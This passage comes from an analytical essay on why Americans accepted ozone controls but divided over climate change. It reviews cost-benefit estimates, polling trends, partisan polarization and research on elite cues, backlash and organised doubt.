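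The Americans also campaigned abroad. The US government used its ambassadors to promote controls and sent scientists to persuade other countries. American environmentalists helped generate television interviews, press articles and parliamentary questions in Britain, so successfully that the British government asked the State Department in April 1987 to restrain them. Lang recalled that the American delegation cultivated the media to raise public expectations and pressure reluctant Europeans.

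This makes a good case that American leadership mattered, but a weaker one that public concern did. Grundmann uses "public" to mean the mass media, so his evidence concerns news coverage. That evidence is also thin, since he counted only eight articles on the subject in the New York Times and two in the German press in the weeks before the signing. European governments eventually accepted a 50% cut even though, according to Sunstein, most of their publics were relatively indifferent to the ozone problem. Lang left open whether they gave way because of the media campaign or because they had reconsidered the risks themselves.

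Other scholars and officials, including Benedick and the political scientist Peter Haas, give more credit to organised science. Haas uses the term "epistemic community" for a network of specialists who share values, standards of evidence and beliefs about causes, and who pursue common policy goals. On this account, such a network gave governments a consistent message and left sceptics with little influence.

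The 1986 assessment fits this account well. In the early 1980s, governments and international bodies could choose from six different reports on ozone. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who helped organise the later assessments, told Grundmann that industry focused on the differences between these reports rather than what they had in common. Watson therefore worked with scientists from several countries to produce a single assessment, which appeared the year before the treaty.

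Grundmann is right that scientists had not agreed on what caused the hole, but they had reached a consensus that was relevant to the treaty. The 1986 assessment warned that continued growth in CFCs would deplete ozone, and governments could act on that forecast without knowing what was happening over Antarctica. However, the Americans and Europeans had the same assessment and still wanted very different treaties, so shared science cannot explain their disagreement. Their different economic interests and the American decision to push hard explain it better.

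### Why Kyoto went the other way

In 1997 governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries but not from developing ones. It required the United States to reduce its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level by 2008–2012. Earlier in 1997, the Senate had voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

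Sunstein argues that perceived costs and benefits at home explain most of the difference between the two treaties. The following estimates are for the United States alone.

| | Montreal Protocol (1985 dollars) | Kyoto Protocol (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Costs | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Net result | $3,554 billion gain | $313 billion loss |
| Net result if the US acted alone | $1,352 billion gain | $325 billion loss |

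The figures imply that the United States would have gained from halving its CFCs even if no other country had joined in. The estimated benefits of Kyoto were small because it would have reduced warming by only about 0.03°C by 2100. Emissions from China, India and other developing countries could keep growing, and past emissions would go on warming the planet.

The Kyoto figures come from a book by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that appeared in 2000, so senators could not have used them in 1997. The book's cost estimates ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits, but even the lowest was well above its estimate of the benefits. Other estimates from the period also varied widely. A Clinton administration analysis estimated that Kyoto would add $70 to $110 a year to the average family's energy bill, while an industry-funded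 study put the annual cost at $2,700 per household. Sunstein acknowledges that most senators do not base their votes on formal cost-benefit analysis, but he argues that both parties had a rough sense that Kyoto would cost a lot and achieve little.

Daniel Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that economists cannot meaningfully apply cost-benefit analysis to climate change, and that Sunstein underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. The second objection partly supports Sunstein's conclusion. Five chemical companies in four countries dominated CFC production, whereas every country emits greenhouse gases through energy, transport and farming. This helps explain why governments found CFCs easier to control.

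Public concern is a weak explanation for why the Senate overwhelmingly supported the ozone treaty but unanimously opposed Kyoto's approach. In November 1997, 40% of Americans worried a great deal about the ozone layer and 24% about global warming. That 16-point difference, though substantial, seems too small to account for near-unanimous votes in opposite directions. Party loyalty does not explain the votes either, since the Senate supported the ozone treaty under a Republican president and opposed Kyoto's approach under a Democratic one.

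### Did the image of a hole make people worry?

The ozone hole may have been easier to worry about than climate change. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, the sociologist Sheldon Ungar (2000) argues that people understood it through "bridging metaphors", familiar images that help them grasp unfamiliar science. They could picture the ozone layer as a shield, with a hole that let something dangerous through. Ungar also calls the ozone hole a "hot crisis", one that seemed immediate, concrete and relevant to everyday life. He thought climate change had neither advantage, although he had found in earlier work that the drought of summer 1988 briefly created a scare about it.

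If Ungar is right, people should have worried more about ozone than about global warming, and they did. The evidence is the 14-point difference in the Roper poll and two surveys that Immerwahr (1999) compares in *Waiting for a Signal*, a report for the research organisation Public Agenda. Gallup interviewed 1,239 adults in May 1989, and Princeton Survey Research interviewed 1,200 in November 1997. The table gives the percentage who worried "a great deal" about each problem.

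| Problem | 1989 | 1997 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution of rivers, lakes and reservoirs | 72% | 61% | −11 |
| Contamination of soil and water by toxic waste | 69% | 59% | −10 |
| Air pollution | 63% | 47% | −16 |
| Damage to the ozone layer | 51% | 40% | −11 |
| Global warming | 35% | 24% | −11 |

Concern about ozone depletion was 16 points higher than concern about global warming in both years. But people worried even more about polluted rivers, toxic waste and dirty air, which had no metaphor like the ozone "hole". People may worry most about pollution they can see, smell or drink. Ozone depletion also differed from global warming in more than its imagery, including its link to skin cancer, so the polls cannot show how much of the 16-point difference came from the idea of a hole.

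Americans seem to have become less worried about the environment in general between 1989 and 1997, which may explain the fall in worry about ozone better than the treaty's success does. Governments had agreed in 1990 to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and atmospheric concentrations of ozone-depleting chemicals had been declining since 1994. But worry about ozone and worry about global warming both fell by 11 points, although no comparable solution was in place for warming, and worry about air pollution fell further. The two firms' methods may also have differed, although they used nearly identical questions.

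Ungar claims that the ozone hole produced some public understanding as well as concern, but the evidence for understanding is weaker. Immerwahr held focus groups with about 50 people in 1997 and 1998, and many confused ozone depletion with global warming. One woman in Des Moines said that pollution was raising the earth's temperature and that this was destroying the ozone layer. These groups were too small to represent the country, but a national Gallup poll in November 1997 found similar confusion. In that poll, 35% of respondents called nuclear power plants a major cause of global warming and 36% said the same of aerosol sprays, although most American sprays had contained no CFCs for nearly twenty years.

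The ozone hole may have been so easy to picture that people also used it to understand global warming. Researchers whom Grundmann quotes found in the mid-1990s that Americans understood the greenhouse effect mainly as part of the ozone problem. Someone who thought that way could have been worried about global warming and still believed that the best response was to avoid spray cans.

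## Did worry about climate change grow as scientists came to agree?

Scientists became much surer of human-caused warming after the late 1980s, but Americans did not become steadily more worried about it. Concern rose and fell for nearly thirty years, then settled at a higher level from 2017, except among Republicans. By the late 1990s, well before that increase, most Americans had heard of global warming and expected it to happen, although scientists were still cautious about whether humans had already caused any.

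### When did scientists agree?

Carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas traps heat in the atmosphere. In 1938 G. S. Callendar presented sketchy evidence that this was already warming the planet, and nearly every climate expert rejected his argument. By the end of the 1970s scientific opinion had settled on warming as the most likely outcome, according to *The Public and Climate*, a history from the American Institute of Physics (Weart 2018). Scientists expected the warming to become evident around 2000.

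Scientists agreed less about how much warming would matter. In October 1983 the EPA warned that the rise in temperature could be catastrophic. Days later the National Academy of Sciences issued a much calmer report, which a New York Times writer summed up as "the greenhouse effect is for real but we can live with it".

The IPCC grew more confident over time. In 2001 it concluded that greenhouse gases were "likely" to be causing a sustained warming. In 2007 it called the evidence that the planet was warming "unequivocal", and in 2023 it extended that certainty to the cause, writing that human activities had "unequivocally caused global warming".

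Researchers measure the consensus either by recording the positions taken in published papers, as Naomi Oreskes did in 2004, or by asking scientists directly. Both methods involve judgement, because many climate papers have no reason to discuss what causes warming, and a survey's result depends on who counts as an expert. A review by Cook and colleagues found that six studies put agreement on human-caused warming at between 90% and 100% of climate scientists, and a more recent study put it as high as 98%. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a long-running national survey by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, measures public knowledge against these results. The range of estimates hardly affects the comparison with public opinion, because even the lowest is far above the level of agreement most Americans believe exists.

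The date of the consensus therefore depends on what scientists were agreeing about. By about 1980 they broadly expected the climate to warm, but they took another twenty years or so to agree that people had already caused some warming.

### How Americans heard about it

In 1981, 38% of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect, and in 1986 the share was still about two in five. It then roughly doubled in three years, reaching 58% in September 1988 and 79% in 1989. By 2006, 91% had heard of global warming. These figures come from several polling firms that asked different questions, but the rise is too large for wording to explain.

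Early measures of concern are harder to interpret. The share of Americans who considered the greenhouse effect a very serious problem rose from 12% in 1982 to 24% in 1986, but Kasperson notes that people gave this answer after hearing an explanation. Most respondents in 1986 had never heard of the problem before, so many were rating something they had just learned about.

The big change came in the summer of 1988, when a severe drought and heat wave hit much of the United States. On 23 June James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a Senate hearing "with 99% confidence" that a long-term warming trend was under way, and said he strongly suspected the greenhouse effect was causing it. Major American newspapers printed about ten times as many articles on global warming that year as in 1987. In a September poll, 53% of voters called the greenhouse effect "extremely" or "very" serious.

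Many climate experts thought Hansen had claimed more than the evidence supported, and some rebuked him publicly. As with spray cans in 1975, the public became alarmed while scientists were still arguing.

### Worry went up and down

Since 1989, Gallup (2025) has asked Americans how much they personally worry about global warming. The table compares the share who worried "a great deal" with the state of the science in the same year.

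| Year | State of the science | Worried "a great deal" |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Most experts expect warming but dispute whether it has begun | 35% |
| 2001 | IPCC: greenhouse gases are "likely" to be causing sustained warming | 33% |
| 2007 | IPCC: the evidence of warming is "unequivocal" | 41% |
| 2023 | IPCC: human activities have "unequivocally" caused warming | 39% |

The share rose by four points over 34 years, while scientists went from disputing whether warming had begun to having no doubt about its cause. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so the increase could be due to chance.

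The changes in between were much larger. Worry fell to 24% in 1997, climbed to 40% in 2000 and dropped to 26% in 2004. It then rose to 41% in 2007 and fell again to 28% in 2010 and 25% in 2011. Scientists did not become less certain in any of these periods, so their findings cannot explain the falls.

Some of this movement is noise. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 28% in March 1999 to 34% a month later. Worry about polluted rivers also rose by six points that month, and worry about air pollution by five, so people seem to have become readier to express environmental worries of every kind. Gallup dropped "the greenhouse effect" from its wording in 2009 and later added "climate change", but worry did not jump with either change.

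The share who worried a great deal averaged 31% in the polls from 1989 to 1999, 34% from 2000 to 2009, and 31% from 2010 to 2016. From 2017 to 2026 it averaged 43% and never fell below 39%. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports a figure of 44% for March 2026, just below the record of 46% in 2020. Concern therefore took 28 years from the first poll to reach a higher level and stay there. The increase from 37% in 2016 to 45% in 2017 followed an unusually warm winter and a change of president, but no comparable change in the science.

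Worry about climate change has risen relative to worry about other environmental problems. In 1989, 63% worried about air pollution and 35% about global warming. By 2026 the figures were 40% and 44%, so the order had reversed, mainly because worry about air pollution fell. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, found that until 2010 concern about global warming rose and fell with concern about air and water pollution, and she suspected a common cause such as the state of the economy. But between 2010 and 2026 worry about global warming rose by 16 points, while worry about air pollution rose by only two.

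### Most people already believed it

Belief in global warming was common well before concern increased. In November 1997, 48% of Americans told Gallup that the effects of warming had already begun, another 36% expected them later, and 9% thought they would never happen.

The share who think warming has begun or will begin was about the same in 2026 (83%) as in 1997 (84%), while the share who say it will never happen rose from 9% to 14%. The timing people expect has changed, and 61% now say that the effects have begun. The share who expect warming to pose a serious threat to them or their way of life rose from 25% in 1997 to 45% in 2026. Like worry, it fell for a time, from 40% in 2008 to 32% in 2010.

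Americans' belief in a human cause has grown little since 2001, although the evidence for it has strengthened. When Gallup first asked that year, 61% attributed rising temperatures more to pollution from human activities than to natural changes. A majority thus already accepted a human cause in the year the IPCC called it likely. The figure fell to 50% in 2010, reached 68% in 2017 and stood at 64% in 2026, only three points higher than in 2001.

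Other surveys give lower figures. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, a Pew Research Center report (Kennedy and Pula, 2026), found that 48% of Americans thought the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity, and the Yale and George Mason survey found 59%. All three polls took place in March and April 2026, so the differences come mainly from the questions. Gallup asks people to choose between human and natural causes, while Pew also lets them say there is no solid evidence of warming (12%) or that they are not sure (17%).

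Among people who chose either a human or a natural cause, 66% chose a human cause in Gallup's poll and 69% did in each of the other two surveys. The surveys differ mostly in how many Americans have a view at all. Pew's series has been as flat as Gallup's, staying between 45% and 53% since 2016.

### The parties move apart

Average worry stayed stable even as a large gap opened between Democrats and Republicans. Guber compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked how much people worried about six environmental problems, including global warming. In 1990, Democrats, independents and Republicans worried almost equally. By 2000, Republicans had begun to worry less than the other two groups. By 2010, the gap had widened on every problem, and most of all on global warming.

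To measure the change, Guber scored each of the six answers from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a great deal") and added them up, for a total from 0 to 18. She then estimated how much party and ideology predicted a person's score, after allowing for age, education, income, race and gender. In 2010, each step from Republican to independent to Democrat added 0.96 points to the predicted score, and each step from conservative to moderate to liberal added 1.27. A liberal Democrat is two steps from a conservative Republican on both, so the predicted difference was (2 × 0.96) + (2 × 1.27) = 4.46 points. The same calculation gives 2.13 points for 2000 and 1.03 for 1990.

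The scale includes water pollution and rainforests, so it does not isolate the gap on climate change. Gallup has also asked about climate change alone, and the table gives some of those results by party from 1998 onwards.

| Gallup question | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of warming have already begun | 1998 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| | 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 |
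| | 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |
| Warming is due more to human activities | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |
| Worry "a great deal" | 2025 | 70% | 8% | 62 |

In 1998 Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to say that warming had begun. Ten years later they were 35 points apart, mainly because Democrats had become more convinced. Republicans moved less at first, but the share who accepted a human cause fell from a majority in 2001 to just over a quarter in 2026, while scientists moved in the opposite direction.

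Worry split in much the same way. Between 2009–2016 and the years since, the average share who worried a great deal rose from 49% to 69% among Democrats and from 29% to 45% among independents, but fell from 15% to 11% among Republicans. The Republican share reached a record low of 6% in 2026. Small changes from one year to the next mean little, because each party makes up only part of a sample of about 1,000, but a 62-point gap is far too large to be sampling error. Some of the gap may still come from people changing parties.

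Guber also found that the party split was wider among people who said they understood global warming well. Democrats who claimed a good understanding were more worried than other Democrats, while Republicans who claimed one were less worried than other Republicans. The learning account does not predict this pattern. But people who say they understand a subject may not, and a study from the time of the Kyoto talks found that party mattered most among people who said they knew little.

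Republicans' views on climate change differ by age. In the Pew survey, 48% of Republicans under 30 said the federal government was doing too little about it, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. The partisan gap is also smaller on some policies than on belief. According to the politics report from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, 56% of conservative Republican voters and 94% of liberal Democrats support regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. Many Republicans who do not blame people for warming would apparently still accept some limits on emissions.

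### Few people know how far scientists agree

Many Americans do not realize how strongly scientists agree about climate change. In April 2026, 54% said that most scientists think global warming is happening, while 25% thought scientists disagreed a lot and 19% did not know enough to say. This is an easy test of awareness, since it covers only what "most" scientists think and only whether warming is happening.

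Far fewer people know how strong the agreement is. Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2021), in *Climate Change in the American Mind, September 2021*, reported that 24% of Americans knew that more than 90% of climate scientists were convinced of human-caused warming, up nine points from an implied 15% in November 2016. The figure fell to 20% in *Climate Change in the American Mind, April 2022*, and was still 20% in the spring 2023 survey.

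Two decades after scientists had largely settled the question, only one American in five knew how strongly they agreed. The other 80% did not all think scientists were divided. Someone who guessed that 85% of climate scientists agreed would count as wrong, and in 2022 a quarter of respondents said they did not know.

Distrust cannot explain all of this, because 71% of registered voters say they trust climate scientists as a source of information about global warming. Many people may not hear from them. The share of Americans who hear about global warming in the media at least once a month fell from a peak of 57% in the early 2020s to 39% in 2026. The more basic measure of perceived consensus also fell, from 58% in spring 2023 to 54%, though a change that small could be due to chance.

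### It is still not a priority for most people

The salience of climate change has changed less than concern about it. In 2010 global warming ranked last among the eight environmental problems in Gallup's poll. It has since moved up, but much of that rise came after 2016, nearly three decades after most Americans first heard of the problem. In 2026 more people still worried a great deal about polluted rivers and lakes (50%) and the environmental impact of AI data centres (46%) than about global warming, according to UPI (2026).

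Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to consider climate change a political priority. In April 2026, 49% of registered voters thought it should be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress. The share was 84% among liberal Democrats, 70% among other Democrats, 36% among liberal and moderate Republicans, and 11% among conservative Republicans.

People can call an issue a priority without giving anything up, and the same voters showed much less commitment when the question involved a choice. While 58% would prefer a candidate who supports action on global warming, 59% said a congressional candidate's position on fossil fuels would not decide their vote. Most Americans (69%) rarely or never discuss global warming with family and friends. One in ten registered voters had contacted a government official in the past year to urge action on it, and 2% were taking part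 in a campaign.

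## Who moved American opinion on climate change?

In 1998 Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to believe that global warming had begun, but ten years later they were 35 percentage points apart. The evidence suggests that politicians divided first and that voters then followed their own side's leaders. It is less clear how much of the Republican shift was a backlash against Democrats who endorsed the science. Conservative think tanks, industry groups and a few contrarian scientists also ran an organised campaign to question that science, and its effect is even harder to measure.

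### The Kyoto debate of 1997

On 6 October 1997 the Clinton administration began a campaign for the Kyoto treaty with a televised White House conference. President Clinton and Vice President Al Gore argued that global warming was a real threat, while many prominent Republicans and conservatives expressed doubt. In *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) measured public opinion before and after this debate. They interviewed 688 adults by telephone in the three weeks before the conference, and asked 725 others the same questions between late December and mid-February.

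Newspapers ran 519 stories on global warming in the last three months of 1997, up from 214 in the previous three, and the main television networks ran 224, up from 12. As coverage grew, the share of people who had given the issue at least a moderate amount of thought rose from 54% to 65%.

National opinion hardly moved, however. Before the debate, 77% of Americans thought the world had been warming, and afterwards 79% did. The share who expected climate change to be a very or extremely serious problem went from 33% to 32%. But the views of committed Democrats and Republicans had moved apart, so *American Opinion on Global Warming*, published in Resources, warned that anyone who looked only at the national figures would reach "exactly the wrong conclusion".

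| Share who agreed | Strong Democrats, before and after | Strong Republicans, before and after | Gap in points, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world has been warming | 73%, 87% | 68%, 69% | 5, 18 |
| The world will warm in future | 75%, 77% | 66%, 55% | 9, 22 |
| The government should limit air pollution by businesses | 88%, 94% | 84%, 80% | 4, 14 |
| Countries that receive US aid should have to cut pollution | 74%, 84% | 67%, 70% | 7, 14 |

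Strong Democrats moved towards Clinton's position on every question. Strong Republicans moved well away from it on future warming and slightly away on limits for businesses, but not on the other two questions. Most of the widening of the gap between the parties therefore came from Democrats who followed their own leaders.

The learning account does not explain this well. In September 1997, two years after the IPCC had pointed to a human influence on the climate, strong partisans were still only five points apart on whether the world had warmed. People were surer of their opinions after the debate, but the share who claimed to know a lot or a moderate amount about the subject did not rise.

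The partisan results come from small groups, and the two surveys questioned different people. If each group of strong partisans had 120 members in each survey, the 13-point growth in the first gap would have a margin of error of about 15 points. All four gaps grew, so chance is a less likely explanation, but the four results are not independent because the same people answered all four questions within each survey. Gallup still found no real gap between ordinary Democrats and Republicans in 1998, so the split may have started among strong partisans and spread to the rest later.

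Republicans heard Clinton endorse the science and their own leaders question it in the same few weeks. The surveys therefore also cannot show whether those who changed their minds were reacting against Clinton or following their own leaders.

### What makes national concern rise and fall?

A single before-and-after comparison is of little use for studying longer swings, such as when Americans' worry rose between 2004 and 2007 and then fell by 2010. To explain these swings, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, built a quarterly index of Americans' concern from 74 surveys taken between 2002 and 2010.

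The surveys used different questions, so the researchers could not just average the results. They used a method devised by the political scientist James Stimson, which compares each question only with earlier uses of the same question. Suppose one pollster finds 60% of people worried in 2005 and 66% in 2006. Another, with a more demanding question, finds 30% worried in 2006 and 27% in 2007. The first pollster's figure rose by a tenth and the second's fell by a tenth, so an index that starts at 100 in 2005 reaches 110 in 2006 and drops to 99 in 2007. With many overlapping questions, a computer program combines all these proportional changes and gives more weight to questions whose results move with the others.

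Brulle and colleagues then tested five possible influences on the index: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, elite cues and campaigning by advocacy groups. They also allowed for the state of the economy. Elite cues and the economy had the largest effects, while extreme weather had none. Media coverage also had an effect, but the amount of coverage depended largely on politicians and the economy.

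Columbia Climate School's *What Really Sways Public Opinion on Climate Change* reports that statements by Democrats in Congress raised concern more than anything else did, and Republican votes in Congress did most to lower it. Scientific information had a small effect. Major assessment reports and articles in popular science magazines raised concern somewhat, while papers in scientific journals, which few people read, made no detectable difference. The whole model accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in concern.

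That 80% is less impressive than it sounds. The index has only 36 quarterly values over nine years, and concern in one quarter usually resembles concern in the quarter before. When the researchers added the previous quarter's concern to the model, none of the other influences had a statistically significant effect. They left it out of their main results, arguing that it can hide real effects when the causes themselves drift over time. Statisticians have made the same argument, but the finding still depends on leaving out the previous quarter's concern, which is debatable.

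Carmichael and Brulle (2017), in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, extended the analysis to the end of 2013, using a method that traces indirect effects, such as a politician's speech that leads to news coverage, which then worries people. Elite cues and the economy again influenced concern. Scientific information, which had a small effect in the earlier study, now had none, but weather did have an effect. Carmichael and colleagues (2017) studied Democrats and Republicans separately and found that extreme weather increased concern in neither party. The findings on weather therefore depend on the model. The finding on elite cues held in both analyses of national concern, but the second is not an independent check because two of the same researchers produced it from much of the same data.

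The index also measures only the country as a whole, so it can hide a backlash. If a Democratic senator's speech raised Democrats' concern more than it lowered Republicans' concern, the index would still rise.

Scientists may also have influenced opinion indirectly, despite the weak result for scientific information. Al Gore's film about climate change, *An Inconvenient Truth*, came out in 2006, and a major IPCC report followed in 2007. *Partisan Polarization Widens in the U.S.* (Dunlap et al., 2016) describes how the report reinforced the film's message. If Democratic politicians repeated scientists' findings, the model would attribute the effect to the politicians. Writing for the Scholars Strategy Network, Brulle and Jenkins concluded that communication focused only on education was unlikely to raise public concern and had to be part of a political strategy. That is a reasonable reading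 of their results, but scientists may still have supplied the message that politicians repeated.

### Did Democrats drive Republicans away?

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that Republicans became more sceptical about climate change largely because Democrats urged them to be concerned. To test this, they used nearly 200 polls to measure climate scepticism by quarter from 2001 to 2014, and by year from 1986. They used software to track messages from each party's politicians in news coverage of the issue, then compared the two sets of measurements over time.

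Republican scepticism was strongly associated with Democratic messages in the news, and the messages tended to come first. This order is what backlash would produce. The researchers set out the rest of their case in The Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, an essay for an environmental research group. They give two reasons for thinking that Republican voters were reacting to Democrats more than obeying their own leaders:

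- **Democrats were far more prominent.** At times more than half of news stories about climate change mentioned Democratic politicians. Republican cues became rarer after 2001 and eventually appeared in fewer than 10% of stories.
- **Democrats were also clearer.** Since the 1990s, between 90% and 100% of their messages had supported the scientific consensus or action to limit warming. Republican messages were mixed, and fewer than 20% cast doubt on climate science while George W. Bush was president.

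Gore is their main example. In 2007 he featured in nearly a quarter of network television broadcasts about climate change and in more than half of the stories on Fox News, a channel popular with conservatives. Around the time his film came out, 75% of Republicans had an unfavourable view of him. Many conservatives therefore heard about climate change from a politician they already disliked.

The number of messages is a rough guide to their influence, though. A Republican voter may give one remark from a trusted senator more weight than ten from Gore. Democratic messages could also come before Republican scepticism without causing it, for instance if Democrats spoke out while preparing legislation that Republicans disliked. Merkley and Stecula count both support for the science and support for action as pro-climate, so their news data cannot show whether Republicans were rejecting Democrats,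 the science or the proposed policies.

An experiment by Merkley and Stecula comes closer to isolating the effect of who delivers the message. They recruited about 3,000 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science then gave more sceptical answers about it. This is good evidence that backlash can occur. But people who take surveys for money online do not represent the country, and the experiment measured their answers shortly after they saw a message. Some Republicans may have been expressing dislike of Democrats without changing their beliefs about the climate.

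Party cues may also have less effect outside experiments, because real news articles are longer and politicians' positions are often harder to spot in them. In *The effect of real-news party cues*, Skytte (2025) tested this in an experiment using a sample of 70 real articles and found that most people barely changed their policy views. This is evidence against large effects from any single story, but the parties moved apart on climate over many years and thousands of stories. Opinions on policy may also respond differently from beliefs about whether the planet is warming.

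Between 1998 and 2008, the share of Americans who told Gallup that warming had begun rose by 30 points among Democrats and fell by six among Republicans. Most of that divergence therefore came from Democrats becoming more convinced, which a Republican backlash against Democrats cannot directly explain. Backlash could still have mattered more than the six-point fall suggests, because Republicans heard much of the same news and might also have become more convinced if Gore had not been the messenger.

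Republicans account for more of the change since 2008. By 2026 the share of Republicans who said warming had begun had fallen by another 13 points, while the share of Democrats had risen by six. But Republican leaders had also become more openly hostile by then. During Barack Obama's second term, more than 40% of their messages rejected climate science or action to limit warming. Backlash and loyalty to their own leaders would therefore have pushed Republican voters in the same direction during the period when they moved most.

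### Why evolution did not follow the same pattern

Many conservatives reject the scientific consensus on climate change, and conservatives are also more likely than liberals to doubt evolution. If they doubted both because they distrusted scientists in general, or because both findings conflicted with their values, following the news should have a similar effect on both doubts. If politicians created the doubts about climate change, conservatives who follow the news should be more sceptical than other conservatives about climate change but not about evolution, which politicians discuss much less.

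Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found the second pattern. How much news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their climate scepticism, but it had no influence on their views about evolution. This matches Guber's result in the previous section that the parties differed most among people who said they understood global warming.

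Conservatives who follow the news closely may differ from other conservatives in many ways, including how conservative they are, so Tesler looked at how the pattern had changed over time. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. Conservative values alone therefore cannot explain why attentive conservatives later became the most sceptical. Either what they heard must have changed, or a new event must have made their values seem relevant to the subject.

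An experiment in the same study suggested that Americans would doubt human-caused warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it. It also suggested that growing agreement in Congress about evolution would not reduce Americans' doubts about it.

The comparison with evolution is imperfect because people often learn about evolution in childhood, from schools, parents and churches, and may have settled opinions long before they follow politics. Most Americans first heard of global warming as a news story in the late 1980s. Tesler's results may therefore show that leaders have more influence on opinion about new subjects than old ones, rather than that climate change is unusual. Either interpretation supports the cue account, since Zaller also expected politicians to have the most influence where people have few opinions of their own.

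Tesler agrees with Merkley and Stecula that politicians influence opinion, but they emphasise different politicians. Tesler's experiment shows the effect Republicans in Congress could have by endorsing the science, whereas Merkley and Stecula stress the effect Democrats had by endorsing it. The two effects are compatible, and Merkley and Stecula cite an experiment in which messages from Republican politicians who accepted the consensus reduced denial among Republicans. They also hold Republican leaders partly responsible for what they failed to say, since few of them gave the voters who trusted them a reason to believe scientists.

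### How much did organised doubt matter?

Many historians and journalists explain the spread of climate denial differently. The best-known version of their explanation is in *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. In their account, conservative think tanks, industry groups, politicians and contrarian scientists spent decades misleading the public. Journalists unwittingly helped them by giving both sides similar space, even though nearly all the evidence supported one side.

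Merkley and Stecula searched news coverage from 1984 to 2014 and found fewer of this campaign's messages than there should be if it reached the public mainly through the news. Climate deniers appeared in no more than 25% of articles. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16% of their messages denied climate science, and most of those came around the time of the Kyoto debate. Of the articles Merkley and Stecula coded by hand, only 8% gave doubts equal standing with the consensus or rejected the science more openly.

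Krosnick and colleagues' count of news stories from October to December 1997 also shows that explicit denial was uncommon. In 61% of newspaper stories and 79% of television stories, someone said that global warming was real. Only 15% of newspaper stories and 8% of television stories included someone who doubted it, even though this was the height of the Kyoto debate, when opponents of the treaty had strong reason to speak up.

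The timing also fits poorly. Merkley and Stecula found that the share of coverage emphasising scientific uncertainty fell from close to 45% in 1997 to around 10% by 2014. The organised campaign in the media peaked in the late 1990s, but Democrats and Republicans moved furthest apart after that, as denial was becoming less common in the news.

These counts cover newspapers and television, but doubt could also spread through the talk radio and websites that conservatives followed, and through the advertisements that business groups paid for during the Kyoto debate. Fox News, which the researchers did study, was far more likely than other outlets to dispute the consensus. Journalists could also leave people uncertain without quoting any deniers. Fewer than 40% of relevant stories emphasised how far scientists agreed on the causes of climate change, which may help explain why so few Americans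 know how strong the agreement is.

Organised doubt could also have reached voters through politicians. Merkley and Stecula accept that the campaign may have had an important influence on Republican office holders. If it did, organised doubt and elite cues are two steps in the same process, so evidence for one does not count against the other.

Statistical models of public opinion can miss this kind of indirect influence. Suppose think tanks persuade 20 senators to vote against climate legislation, and the votes lower public concern by five points. A model that includes both the votes and the think tanks' work would attribute all five points to the votes and none to the think tanks, even though the votes would not have happened without the think tanks.

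To separate the two, researchers would need a case in which one changed without the other. For instance, if a large company stopped funding think tanks for reasons unrelated to politics, researchers could check whether politicians' positions changed and whether voters' beliefs changed afterwards. None of the studies of American opinion described here includes such a test. Based on these studies, deniers in mainstream news are unlikely to be the main reason the public divided, but the studies provide little evidence about why Republican politicians took the positions they did.

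### Do leaders persuade voters or follow them?

Politicians may follow their voters as well as lead them. Republican leaders may have questioned climate science because their voters already did.

This is unlikely to explain how the division began. Before the Kyoto debate, 68% of strong Republicans thought the world had been warming, so leaders who expressed doubt were not repeating a majority view in their party. Tesler's finding that attentive conservatives trusted climate scientists in the 1990s supports the same conclusion. Democratic leaders were closer to their voters, most of whom already agreed with Clinton. Krosnick and colleagues suggest that Clinton may have wanted to make the issue more important to people rather than to change their minds. The share who called global warming extremely important to them personally rose from 9% to 11% during the debate.

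Voters probably had more influence on Republican leaders later. The leaders' messages became more hostile to climate science and policy under Obama, as the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, gained strength. Many Republican voters were already sceptical, so a Republican politician who endorsed climate action risked losing their support. Once both voters and leaders had become more sceptical, each group reinforced the other's position.

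Close elections offer a cleaner test of whether leaders influence voters. When a candidate wins by a very small margin, the outcome is nearly random, so states where a Republican barely won should otherwise resemble states where a Republican barely lost. *Political Parties and Climate Change Skepticism* (Meyer 2018) compared such states after elections for governor and found that electing a Republican significantly reduced residents' belief in global warming. Prior opinion cannot easily explain the difference, because voters in both groups of states had been almost evenly split.

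Meyer's finding that overall belief in warming was lower under Republican governors also suggests that governors' own positions influenced belief more than any backlash did. If people mainly reacted against the other party's leaders, a Republican governor should have made Democrats more convinced of warming, and a Democratic governor should have made Republicans less convinced. But governors also appoint officials, change policies and affect what the local news covers, and any of these could have changed people's beliefs.

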